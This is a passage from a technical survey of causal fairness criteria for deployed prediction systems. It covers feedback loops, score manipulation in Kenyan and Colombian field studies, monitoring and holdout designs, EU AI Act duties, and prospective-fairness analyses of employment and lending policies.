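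To compute that term, the model needs each person's group as an input, and people with the same knowledge get different scores. The method therefore gives up counterfactual fairness of the score to achieve it for the outcome. It also violates the path criterion, because no resolving variable lies between A and the score. Zuo and colleagues offer a version that equalises only the influence along paths the user considers unfair, but it also has to treat the groups differently.

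In simulated data, the average difference between a person's future outcome and the one they would have had in the other group was 1.296 under both an unconstrained model and a counterfactually fair one, and zero under the researchers' model. The researchers' model also predicted much more accurately than the counterfactually fair one, with a mean squared error of 0.064 compared with 0.520, though the unconstrained model's error was lower still, at 0.036. The results for 21,791 law students, with sex as the sensitive attribute, are less impressive. The future difference in first-year grades fell from 0.026 to zero, but grades in this dataset run from −4 to 4, so there was hardly any difference to remove. The error rose from 0.393 to 0.529. In both tests the researchers simulated how people respond, so the results do not show that real students would study harder if a formula rewarded them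 more steeply.

### Retraining, and people who stop applying

Researchers studying performative prediction have mostly looked for stable models, which retraining leaves unchanged. Jin and colleagues show that a stable model can be very unfair. In one of their examples, people stay with a service only if its predictions about them are accurate. The model fits the larger group better, so members of the smaller group leave. The next model fits the smaller group even worse, and eventually none of its members remain.

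In another example, both groups stay the same size and everyone shifts their features by the same amount to get a better score. For some starting populations, retraining still widens the accuracy gap between the groups. An equal shift creates no new arrow from A, so the result of the path criterion would not change.

Adding a standard fairness method at each retraining may not help. One such method gives more weight to whichever group the model currently serves worse. Jin and colleagues give a two-group example in which this makes the model's only parameter alternate between 0.2 and −0.2 indefinitely, because each correction attracts the group it favours and drives away the other. They propose mechanisms that provably keep the process stable while reducing unfairness. Their fairness measures are differences in accuracy and participation, so the guarantee does not extend to causal paths.

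Any criterion that describes a score and not the people who receive it has a particular problem when a group leaves. In Pagan and colleagues' simulation of the sampling loop, users who do not get the recommendation leave the platform, and newcomers tend to resemble the users who remain. One group shrinks from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. The formula would still give the users who left the same scores if they had stayed, so a causal test gives the same result at the end as at the start.

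Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a simulator of repeated lending in which people apply less often after their group has been rejected often. They trained lenders under two kinds of constraint. The first, equal opportunity, applied to the lender's decisions. The lender satisfied it early on, and then pursued profit without any further effect from the constraint. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. The second kind applied to wealth. A lender penalised for the difference in average wealth between the groups closed that gap, served nearly everyone, and still made two-thirds of the maximum profit.

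Some of this success comes from the simulator's assumption that borrowers get richer if they repay a loan and lose nothing if they default, which means lending can never hurt them. Hu and Zhang's simulation is more realistic in this respect, because a default worsens the customer's finances. Under that rule, a lender who approved nearly everyone could leave the poorer group further behind.

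## Evidence of upstream change, and ways to monitor it

Hu and Zhang, Pagan and colleagues, and Palit and colleagues all simulated how people respond to a score, but Zezulka and Genin's condition, that the causal structure upstream of the prediction stays constant, concerns real people. The field studies below show what can make the condition fail, but not how often it holds.

### A scoring app in Nairobi

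Some Kenyan lenders compute a credit score from how applicants use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) imitated such a lender with an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how 1,557 people in Nairobi used their phones. Regulations kept them from lending, so they paid participants under rules they assigned at random each week.

In control weeks, the payment did not depend on behaviour. In other weeks it rewarded a single behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the last part of the study, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them from their phone use as, for example, high earners.

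People did more of what the single-behaviour rules paid for. Each extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours added only half a person. The individual estimates are noisy, but a joint test rejects the hypothesis that none of the rewarded behaviours changed (p < 0.001). A score can also change features that it does not use. Paying for missed incoming calls increased the number of texts, perhaps because people texted their contacts to ask for a call.

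In the last part of the study, some participants knew only what the app was designed to predict, while others also saw how much each behaviour counted. The error in the table is the typical gap between what people were paid under the standard rule and what they should have been paid.

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated changes in the rewarded direction | 38.5% | 75.4% |
| Statistically significant, in the rewarded direction | 14.0% | 16.7% |
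| Statistically significant, in the opposite direction | 21.1% | 3.5% |
| Error of the standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |

Disclosure made the standard rule 23% less accurate. When the rule was hidden, its error was close to the $3.66 expected from behaviour in the control weeks, so little changed by this measure. But even with the rule hidden, about 35% of the estimated changes in behaviour were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Participants may have been guessing at the rule, often wrongly. Their behaviour may also have drifted over time, because these weeks came later than the control weeks.

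Simulations greatly exaggerated the damage from manipulation. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that manipulation raised a standard model's squared error from 0.27 to almost 4,000 in invented data. Even the researchers' model of their own participants predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed rule, when the actual error was $4.64.

Whether the response depends on the sensitive attribute A matters for the path criterion. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that people who reported advanced technical skills found it 9% easier to change their behaviour. If 60% of one group and 40% of another had such skills, a disclosed score would create a path from group membership through skill to the features, but the groups' average responses would differ by less than 2%. The 9% is uncertain. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight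 (2026) repeated the estimation many times with only one week of data per person, and the average estimate was that skilled participants found manipulation harder. Individuals differed much more, with those at the 90th percentile of ability finding it twice as easy to manipulate their behaviour as those at the 10th, so groups could differ by more than technical skill alone would produce.

### Televisions and eligibility rules

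Governments that cannot observe incomes often use a household's possessions to decide who gets aid. The 2020 version of the Kenyan paper describes a study by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues in Indonesia, where the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem poorer. The researchers found no sign in sales data that people had bought fewer televisions, which suggests that the question changed what people reported but not what they owned.

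Björkegren and colleagues report that after local officials in Colombia learned the formula that determined eligibility for a welfare programme, their manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. There were also anecdotes of families hiding assets and borrowing each other's children. If officials manipulate scores more readily for one ethnic group, ethnicity affects the score through a path that includes nothing the household did.

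Keeping an algorithm secret delays manipulation but may not prevent it. Björkegren and colleagues retell a news story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in one day.

### Has a feature become related to A?

An operator who relies on the path criterion needs to check whether its premises still hold. This requires records from before the launch: each person's A, features, score and decision, and the model version. The operator also needs the causal graph, with a list of the features that A did not influence at the time.

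The simplest check is to compare the groups' averages on those features at regular intervals. In the earlier certificate example, natives ended up with one more certificate than immigrants on average. If the number of certificates has a standard deviation of three, an employer needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a certificate would take about 14,000 in each group. Such a test can only rule out arrows above a certain strength, but the path criterion depends on whether an arrow exists at all.

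Testing many features for change produces false alarms. If none of 1,000 features had changed, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 50, so the operator should use a stricter threshold or retest the flagged features on new data.

A gap between groups can also arise without a causal path. It may come from a common cause, such as the region people grew up in, or from a change in who applies. And a new path can leave the gap unchanged, as in the earlier landlord example.

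The operator cannot make the comparison if A is missing, and can get the wrong answer if A is recorded for only some people. Suppose natives average four certificates, while half of the immigrants have two and half have four. Immigrants then average three, so the true gap is one. If the immigrants with two certificates leave the question about their origin blank, the gap in the records is zero.

### Have the mechanisms changed?

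For features that A already influenced, the operator can estimate each structural equation before and after launch and compare the coefficients. If an existing arrow changes in strength, a correction that relied on cancellation can fail. A coefficient that moves away from zero suggests a new arrow.

Unmeasured confounding can make this comparison badly wrong. Take the earlier example in which sociability, U, helps applicants both to learn the language and to find work, but nobody records it:

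E = 2A + U + N_E, X = aA + 0.5E + uU + N_X.

Here E is language skills, X is years of experience, a is the advantage of being a native, and u is the effect of sociability on experience. If U and N_E have the same variance, regressing X on A and E gives a coefficient of a − u for A and 0.5 + u/2 for E. The table shows our own calculation of what the operator would find.

| | a | u | Estimated coefficient of A | Estimated coefficient of E |
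|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sociability matters less | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Being a native and sociability both matter more | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

In the second row, natives seem to have gained an advantage, although the effect of being a native has not changed. In the third row, their advantage has grown by half, but the estimate for A is still zero. The coefficient of E has changed in both rows, so a careful operator would notice that something had happened but could not tell what.

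One partial remedy is to test how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn the result. Kareem and Çeliktaş did this for a simulated lender that discriminated directly against women. They calculated that 43% of applicants would get a different decision if their gender changed along disallowed paths only. With the strongest hidden common causes they added, the lower end of the 95% interval was still about 21%, well above their limit of 5%.

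Omitting the graph's direct arrow from gender did more damage. It cut the measured share from 43% to 1.2%, whereas adding an arrow that did not exist raised it only to 44.5%. An operator who is unsure about an arrow should therefore include it. These applicants were synthetic, so the researchers knew the true graph, which a real operator never knows.

### Keeping a group without the score

Even if a feature does now depend on A, the score may not have caused the dependence. The cause does not affect the verdict on the current model, because a new unresolved path violates the criterion whatever its origin. But an operator who wants to know whether withdrawing the score would help has to separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes since launch.

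The most reliable method is a randomised holdout. An employment service could choose by lot which offices use the score, then compare the clients who return a year later. Suppose natives at the offices with the score have gained two certificates on average and immigrants one, while both groups have gained half a certificate at the other offices. The score then added 1.5 certificates for natives and 0.5 for immigrants. Except by chance, a recession or a hidden trait such as sociability cannot explain the difference, because neither affects which offices were chosen to use the score.

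Randomising offices is better than randomising clients if clients talk to each other, because people without a score might otherwise take the same courses as people with one. But the service then needs many offices, and it must withhold the score from some people who might have benefited from it. Detecting a difference between the responses of two equally large groups also takes about four times as many people as detecting an average response of the same size.

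A holdout cannot detect changes that reach every office, such as employers across the country starting to value certificates more. It also misses people who never register and effects that take longer than the trial to appear. It doesn't show which path a change took, either. A new gap may have arisen because caseworkers treated the groups differently, or only because the groups had different scores at the start, and the path criterion can classify these two cases differently. Comparing clients with the same first score could help, but that score was not assigned at random, so hidden common causes become a problem again.

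An operator whose system is already in use everywhere can still introduce random variation. Björkegren and colleagues show how to estimate people's responses in this situation, but their method requires randomly varying how much the rule rewards each behaviour.

### Why a fixed model hides its own influence

If a model always gives the same score for the same features, its effects are very hard to measure without randomisation. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves this for effects on outcomes. The quantity to estimate is E[Y | X = x, do(R = r)], the average outcome of people with features x if the system gave them the score r. A deterministic model gives everyone with features x the same score, so the data contain no one with those features and a different score.

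The same problem arises for features, although Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that features do not respond to the score. (This extension is our own.) In the earlier example, the employer's score was R = 0.5E, and applicants' language skills developed according to

E next = gE + cR.

Substituting the score gives E next = (g + 0.5c)E. If the employer observes that skills grow by a fifth per round, then g + 0.5c = 1.2. This is true if g = 1 and c = 0.4, so that the score causes all the growth, but also if g = 1.2 and c = 0, so that it causes none. The employer cannot tell these cases apart using data collected under this score, however much there is.

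The two explanations imply different results under a new score. When natives are two levels ahead and the employer switches to R = E, the gap grows to 2.8 if the score causes the growth, but only to 2.4 if it does not. For squared error, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' result implies that ignoring the effect of predictions adds an error of α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions, where α is the strength of the effect. The old data are therefore less informative about a new model the more it differs from the old one.

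Adding a small random number to each score solves the problem. Applicants with the same language skills then have different scores, and if each extra point is associated with 0.4 more levels in the next round, c is 0.4. In general, the old system must have had some chance of giving each person the score that the new one would give. Small random changes therefore support conclusions only about similar models. Randomising the decision also works if the score affects people only through the decision. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable, since a lender would have to set interest rates partly at random.

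Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also describe two methods that work without randomisation. The first applies when the score is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect is. For example, if skills would otherwise grow in proportion to E but the score contains E², any influence of E² on later skills must come from the score. The second applies when the system sorts people into classes, and compares people just above and just below the cut-off. Both methods require assumptions about the direct effect, and the second reveals little about people far from the cut-off unless the effects of features and predictions add up. The researchers tested all three methods on census data to which they had added invented effects of predictions, so the tests show that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold in practice.

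Monitoring accuracy cannot replace these checks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged, looks optimal on the data its own deployment produces. An operator may therefore see no reason to change the model even if deployment has made the features depend on A.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, covers feedback in three articles. It regulates feedback most directly for "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers use for hiring and lenders use for credit scoring.

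Article 10 requires providers, roughly the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 15 covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act.

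Article 15's duty on feedback loops does not cover a fixed formula, such as the employer's score for certificates, although the monitoring duty in Article 72 could. None of the three articles mentions causal paths or requires a randomised holdout.

Providers who want to check for bias may need data on ethnicity, religion or health, which EU data protection law treats as special categories. Sex is not a special category, so a service can record it under the ordinary rules. The AI Act's permission to use special-category data has moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data "exceptionally", and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). A provider who wants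 to know whether real applicants have changed should be able to meet this condition. It is less clear whether the permission covers routine monitoring after release, because it refers to the duties in Article 10, which concern the data used to build and test a system.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would spell out the requirements. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

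The monitoring duty in Article 72 seems to have applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 10 and 15 but not Article 72. But the duty is meant to check compliance with requirements that have been postponed, so a provider of a hiring system probably has little to monitor under it before December 2027.

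## Fair predictions and unequal outcomes

Suppose an employment service monitors everything upstream of its score and finds no change. A model that met the path criterion before deployment still meets it, but the gap between women's and men's employment may have doubled. Zezulka and Genin raise this objection themselves, writing that causal fairness is "not probative" of whether an algorithm makes an existing inequality worse, because that inequality arises downstream of the prediction.

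The criterion survives deployment because no path from the sensitive attribute A to the prediction R runs through the decision D or the outcome Y. For the same reason, nothing that happens to D or Y can affect whether the criterion is met, so meeting it does not show whether deployment helps or harms the disadvantaged group.

### Predicting the gap before deployment

Zezulka and Genin propose asking instead how deploying the system would change the inequality that people are worried about. They call this prospective fairness. They leave open how to measure inequality, but for the employment service they use the gap between women's and men's rates of long-term unemployment.

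The service can read the current gap from its records, but it has to predict the gap after deployment. Zezulka and Genin prove a theorem that tells it how. For each gender a,

P_after(Y = 1 | a) = Σ P_before(Y = 1 | a, x, d) × P_before(x | a) × P_after(d | a, x),

where the sum runs over all combinations of features x and decisions d that occur after deployment. The first factor is how often people of this gender with features x became long-term unemployed after decision d. The second is how common those features are in the group. Both come from old records. The third is the new policy, meaning the chance that such a person will now get decision d, and the service has to supply it by saying how caseworkers will use the scores.

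The theorem rests on five assumptions.

- Consistency: the outcome we observe for a person is their potential outcome under the decision they actually received.
- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same gender and features, who gets which decision is unrelated to their potential outcomes.
- No unprecedented decisions: nobody gets a programme that people with their gender and features never got before.
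- Stable effects: people with the same gender and features would fare as well as before in each programme, and as well as before without one.
- No feedback: gender and the features have the same joint distribution as before.

Data cannot confirm unconfoundedness, which Coston and colleagues also had to assume. Zezulka and Genin point out that it holds by design if an algorithm makes every decision, but this helps only after deployment. Records from before deployment come from caseworkers, who may have noticed things about their clients that they never wrote down. The fourth assumption fails if a programme helps some people only by moving them ahead of others in the queue for jobs. A recession could violate the last three at once, but Zezulka and Genin do not count this against the method, because they want to know what the policy itself would change, other things being equal.

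### One score, two policies

Their 2023 paper applies the theorem to an invented employment service. Half of its clients are women, and the rest are called men here for brevity. Women are three times as likely as men to have care obligations, and education is unrelated to gender. Training lowers every client's risk of long-term unemployment by 20 percentage points.

| Care obligations | Education | Share of women | Share of men | Risk without training | Risk with training |
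|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | low | 48% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| yes | high | 12% | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| no | low | 32% | 64% | 50% | 30% |
| no | high | 8% | 16% | 30% | 10% |

The service can train 40% of its clients. At first it chooses trainees at random, and 56% of women and 44% of men become long-term unemployed, a gap of 12 percentage points. It then fits a risk score and considers two ways of using the score, modelled on the Flemish and Austrian services.

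Under the Flemish-style policy, the places go to the clients at highest risk, who are exactly the people with care obligations. The theorem then gives a rate for women of

0.48 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 52%.

The rate for men is 48%, so the gap shrinks to 4 points. Under the Austrian-style policy, the places go to people with middling scores. The rate is then 58% for women and 41% for men, and the gap grows to 17 points.

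Since training helps everyone equally, the gap depends only on how the places are divided. A little algebra, which is not in the paper, gives

gap in points = 12 − 20 × (share of women trained − share of men trained).

The Flemish-style policy trains 60% of women and 20% of men, while the Austrian-style policy trains 29% of women and 56% of men. Overall long-term unemployment is slightly lower under the Austrian-style policy, at 49% instead of 50%, but only because it trains 43% of clients instead of 40%.

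This example does not yet test the path criterion, because the score has gender as an input and would fail. Gender even decides who gets a place under the Austrian-style policy. Men with care obligations and little education have a two-thirds chance of training, while women with the same record have none. This seems to be an accident. Gender affects unemployment in the model only through care, and one can show that the regression would give gender a weight of zero with unlimited data. In a finite sample the weight is slightly off zero, and the upper cut-off happens to fall among people with care obligations and little education, so the tiny weight puts the women on one side and the men on the other. By our calculation, a tiny weight of the opposite sign would have produced a gap of about 13 points rather than 17.

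We can repair the example by computing the score from care obligations and education alone. If care counts as a resolving variable, the only path from gender to the score is blocked and there is no unresolved discrimination. Critics of the Austrian algorithm would dispute that label. If the service gives priority to high-risk clients, it still trains everyone with care obligations, and the gap is again 4 points. Under the Austrian-style policy, suppose the service assigns its places by lottery among the two middle groups, people with both care obligations and high education and people with neither. These groups make up 56% of clients, so each person in them has a five-in-seven chance of a place. The service then trains 31% of women and 49% of men, and the gap grows to about 15.4 points.

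So a score with the same formula and inputs can cut the gap by two-thirds or widen it by more than a quarter, and it satisfies the path criterion in both cases.

A stricter label that does not count care as resolving would not help much. The score could then use only education, which is unrelated to gender, so women and men would get equal shares of the places under any policy and the gap would stay at 12 points. This would avoid the harm of the Austrian-style policy but also prevent the improvement under the Flemish-style policy.

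### A simulation with Swiss records

In their 2024 paper, Zezulka and Genin study the same question using data on real people. They restricted the Swiss records from 2003 to the German-speaking cantons and left out people who had found work before a programme could plausibly have started. This left 64,296 people, and they used half to fit the models and half to test them. Of the six kinds of programme available, the two most effective lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by an estimated 11 percentage points on average, while job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 percentage points.

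They fitted one unconstrained risk score and two fairness-constrained ones, ranked the people in the test sample by each score, and filled the programmes from the top of each ranking until no places were left. One constraint was demographic parity and the other was equal opportunity, which here means that the score should flag equal shares of the women and men who do become long-term unemployed. The table gives the results when the people at highest risk come first and each gets the most effective programme still available.

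| Score | Places | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual rates) | as in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Unconstrained | as in 2003 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal opportunity | as in 2003 | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Unconstrained | five times as many | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal opportunity | five times as many | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

Women have a higher risk, so an unconstrained score puts more of them near the top of the list and they get more of the good places. The constraint brings women's scores closer to men's, which understates women's risk and gives the two sexes roughly equal numbers of places. Both then benefit by a similar amount, and the gap between them stays about the same.

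The differences at the 2003 number of places are small. Women do better than they actually did even under equal opportunity, and the rise in the gap from 3.9 to 4.1 could be noise, since the study does not account for uncertainty in the estimated programme effects. The difference between 0.9 and 3.0 is much larger, but the assumption of stable effects is less plausible there. With five times as many places, programmes would have to work as well as before even though each graduate would compete with many more others for the same jobs.

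The harm in the toy example did not appear either. When people with middling scores had priority, the unconstrained score still narrowed the gap, to 3.4 points with the 2003 places and 1.2 with five times as many. Overall long-term unemployment was the same under both orders of priority. Zezulka and Genin call the dispute between the two policies' supporters a pseudo-conflict, because giving priority to high-risk people does not reduce efficiency. They also find that high-risk people had historically been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to benefit most, so predictions of their poor prospects partly reflected their lower chance of getting those programmes.

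They propose predicting how each person would fare under each programme, instead of predicting a single risk. In the simulation, choosing programmes this way lowered overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points compared with random assignment, and by about 3.7 points with five times as many places. They conclude that accurate predictions of this kind can serve equality. How far this holds may depend on how scarce resources are, since *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) argues that scarcity amplifies relative inequality in algorithmic allocation.

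Zezulka and Genin tested only statistical constraints, so their study doesn't show how a causal constraint would have performed. The unconstrained score, which narrowed the gap most, used gender as an input and would fail the path criterion. If removing the objectionable paths lowered women's predicted risk, women would probably lose places, much as they did under equal opportunity. If the main reasons for women's higher risk counted as resolving, the score could keep most of the difference in predicted risk between women and men. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

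### Loans that lower credit scores

Zezulka and Genin build on work about lending by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), who asked in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* whether fairness criteria help the groups they are meant to protect. In their model, a bank sets a cut-off for each group, and a loan changes the borrower's credit score. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and assumed that a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. A loan therefore helps a borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

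A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. Without a fairness constraint, it refuses some people whom a loan would help, but it makes no loans that do harm on average. Under demographic parity, it must approve the same share of Black and white applicants. In the simulation, it did so by lending to so many Black applicants with a low chance of repayment that Black applicants' average credit score fell. Under equal opportunity, the average didn't fall, and Black borrowers' scores changed about as much as they did without any constraint. When a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan, it lent so cautiously that no criterion lowered the average score.

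Liu and colleagues draw this as an outcome curve, which plots the change in a group's average score against the share of its members who receive loans. The curve rises while the bank adds people who are likely to repay, then falls, and may drop below zero. A fairness criterion can put the group at almost any point on the curve. Parity is most dangerous for a small group, because the bank then prefers to change that group's lending rate rather than the profitable majority's. But if the bank underestimates how well a disadvantaged group repays, it lends the group too little to begin with, so a criterion that makes it lend more is more likely to help.

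The path criterion would have prevented this particular harm, because parity required different cut-offs for Black and white applicants, and such a rule has a direct arrow from race to the decision. However, if the credit score counts as a resolving variable, the bank may use any common cut-off. A borrower with an 80% chance of repayment gains 30 points on average, and one with a 50% chance loses 37.5. A careless lender who sets the cut-off at 50% meets the criterion as well as a careful one who sets it at 80%, even if most of the people harmed belong to one group.

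Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for the outcome directly, by maximising the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. This requires knowing how loans affect borrowers, but not how race affects everything else about them, which they consider an advantage over Kilbertus and colleagues' approach. But Liu and colleagues' solution sets the disadvantaged group's lending rate separately, so it would also usually violate the path criterion.

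Later work has followed this suggestion. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) calls a policy fair if the groups' average scores after the decisions differ by less than a chosen limit. Palit and colleagues, whose simulated lender closed the wealth gap when it was penalised for the gap, write that their result "finally refutes" the delayed-impact finding. That claim seems too strong, because Liu and colleagues showed that constraints on decisions can harm outcomes and recommended constraining outcomes instead. Palit and colleagues also usefully warn that a lender can make two groups' averages almost equal while making nearly all its loans to the same wealthy people within each group.

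### Policies that every stakeholder would replace

Liu and colleagues studied statistical criteria, and Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a similar objection to causal criteria in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. Their example is a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants and sees only their race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect applicants' preparation and, separately, their test scores. The college accepts the influence on preparation but wants to block the separate influence on scores, which can come from test coaching, for instance.

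In Nilforoshan and colleagues' model of admissions, everyone with a say wants more graduates, but they place different weights, zero or more, on admitting students from an underrepresented group. The paper proves that for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that they would all prefer another policy with the same number of places. "Almost every" means roughly that a distribution picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

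In the example, path-specific fairness even forces the college to admit everyone with the same probability, as in a lottery. The definition requires the chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted to equal the average chance of the people this applicant might have been, had race been different along the forbidden path. If that change in race could have led to any test score, the average covers everyone in the other group. Nobody has a better chance than this applicant, so the average can match this applicant's chance only if everyone in the other group has the same chance. The same comparison, starting from someone in the other group, extends this to all applicants.

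The argument fails if race shifts everyone's test score by the same constant c. Each applicant then has exactly one counterfactual score, and the college can satisfy the definition with two cut-offs that differ by c. Kilbertus and colleagues use the same cancellation method in their linear examples. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare in practice.

The criterion of Kilbertus and colleagues leads to the same lottery more directly. If no resolving variable blocks the path from race through opportunities to the test score, the college may use neither the test nor race, and it has no other information. If the test itself counts as resolving, the college may rank applicants by it. The loss from applying the criterion therefore depends heavily on which variables count as resolving.

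The theorem is less worrying than its wording suggests, for two reasons. First, it sets no minimum on how much better the alternative is, so a policy can be dominated by a trivial margin. Second, "every stakeholder" means everyone who cares only about graduates and diversity. The Pareto-efficient policies in the example use separate cut-offs for each race. People who object to that on principle would not prefer those policies, and they are presumably the ones who want a causal constraint. The theorem shows that the constraint worsens outcomes, which its defenders can accept. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) likewise concludes that causal fairness and utility are almost always in tension.

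Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to put the preference for diversity into the objective and choose the policy with the best expected results. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate those results and learn what people want. The objective may itself be unfair, a problem that *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) addresses. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts the theorem and replaces the causal constraints with a "no-worse-off" measure, which compares people's outcomes with those under a baseline treatment. In its college example, a range of Pareto-efficient policies satisfies this measure perfectly.

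### Fair procedure and fair distribution

The natural defence of the path criterion is that it was never meant to predict outcomes. A system can follow a fair procedure without producing a fair distribution, and vice versa. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) measures the two separately and examines how one influences the other. It notes that most research on fair AI has focused on distribution, although earlier work considered procedural fairness the more reliable standard.

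The toy employment service can illustrate all four combinations. If it used gender to decide whom to train, and trained 70% of women and 10% of men, it would still train 40% of its clients, and by the formula above the gap would disappear.

| How the service fills its places | Does the score meet the path criterion? | Gap in points (12 before) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk first, score without gender | yes | 4 |
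| Middle risk only, score without gender | yes | 15.4 |
| 70% of women and 10% of men, score with gender | no | 0 |
| Middle risk only, published score with gender | no | 17 |

The third row shows what the procedural demand protects. Only 60% of women have care obligations, so the service must train some women without them, while at least half of the men who have them get no training. Such a man can complain that someone with better prospects got a place because she is a woman, and closing the gap does not resolve his complaint. But in the second row, women can complain that a policy the service chose has raised their unemployment rate, and their complaint stands even if the score treated care obligations acceptably.

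In this example, a policy that selects only by care obligations and education cannot reduce the gap below 4 points, because training everyone with care obligations already favours women as much as such a policy can. The service has to decide whether closing the rest of the gap is worth treating people differently by gender. Fair procedure and equal outcomes conflict only over those last 4 points, so choosing the first row over the second does not make the procedure less fair.

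Zezulka and Genin object that researchers justify fairness criteria by the fear that algorithms will deepen existing inequalities, but then test something else. They do not deny that procedures matter, or claim that constraints on predictions always make things worse. The defence answers this objection only if nobody presents passing a path test as evidence that the system will not deepen inequality.

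### Applying the path criterion to the outcome

The criterion loses its protection from deployment if we try to combine the two demands by asking which paths lead from A to Y instead of R. Nabi and Benkeser, for example, define an unfair effect as the effect of the sensitive attribute on Y along forbidden paths. The following argument for why the protection is lost is our own.

A path from A to Y can contain the arrow R → D, which deployment adds. In the toy example, the path

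gender → care → R → D → Y

exists only after deployment, alongside the old path gender → care → Y. The verdict on Y may survive, because a resolving variable that blocks every path to R also blocks every longer path that continues through R. But a caseworker who starts to offer training to men and not to women with the same score creates the path A → D → Y, which nothing blocks. The outcome can therefore acquire unresolved discrimination while the score remains free of it.

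Even when deployment doesn't change the verdict, the verdict may not be informative. We might accept that a risk score reflects care obligations but not that people stay unemployed because of them. Care would then be resolving for the score R but not for the outcome Y. The outcome fails this test before deployment and under both policies, since the arrow from care to unemployment is always there. Because the test depends only on whether a path exists, it cannot distinguish a gap of 4 points from one of 15.4.

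The size of the effect does distinguish the policies. The old path contributes 12 points in every case. The new path through the score contributes −8 under the policy that gives priority to high risk and about +3.4 under the policy that favours the middle groups, for totals of 4 and 15.4. But to calculate these numbers in advance, the service must know how caseworkers will use the scores, how well training works for each kind of client, and whether the clients will change. Zezulka and Genin's theorem makes assumptions about all three, and the effect along the new path is hard to predict because deployment changes them.
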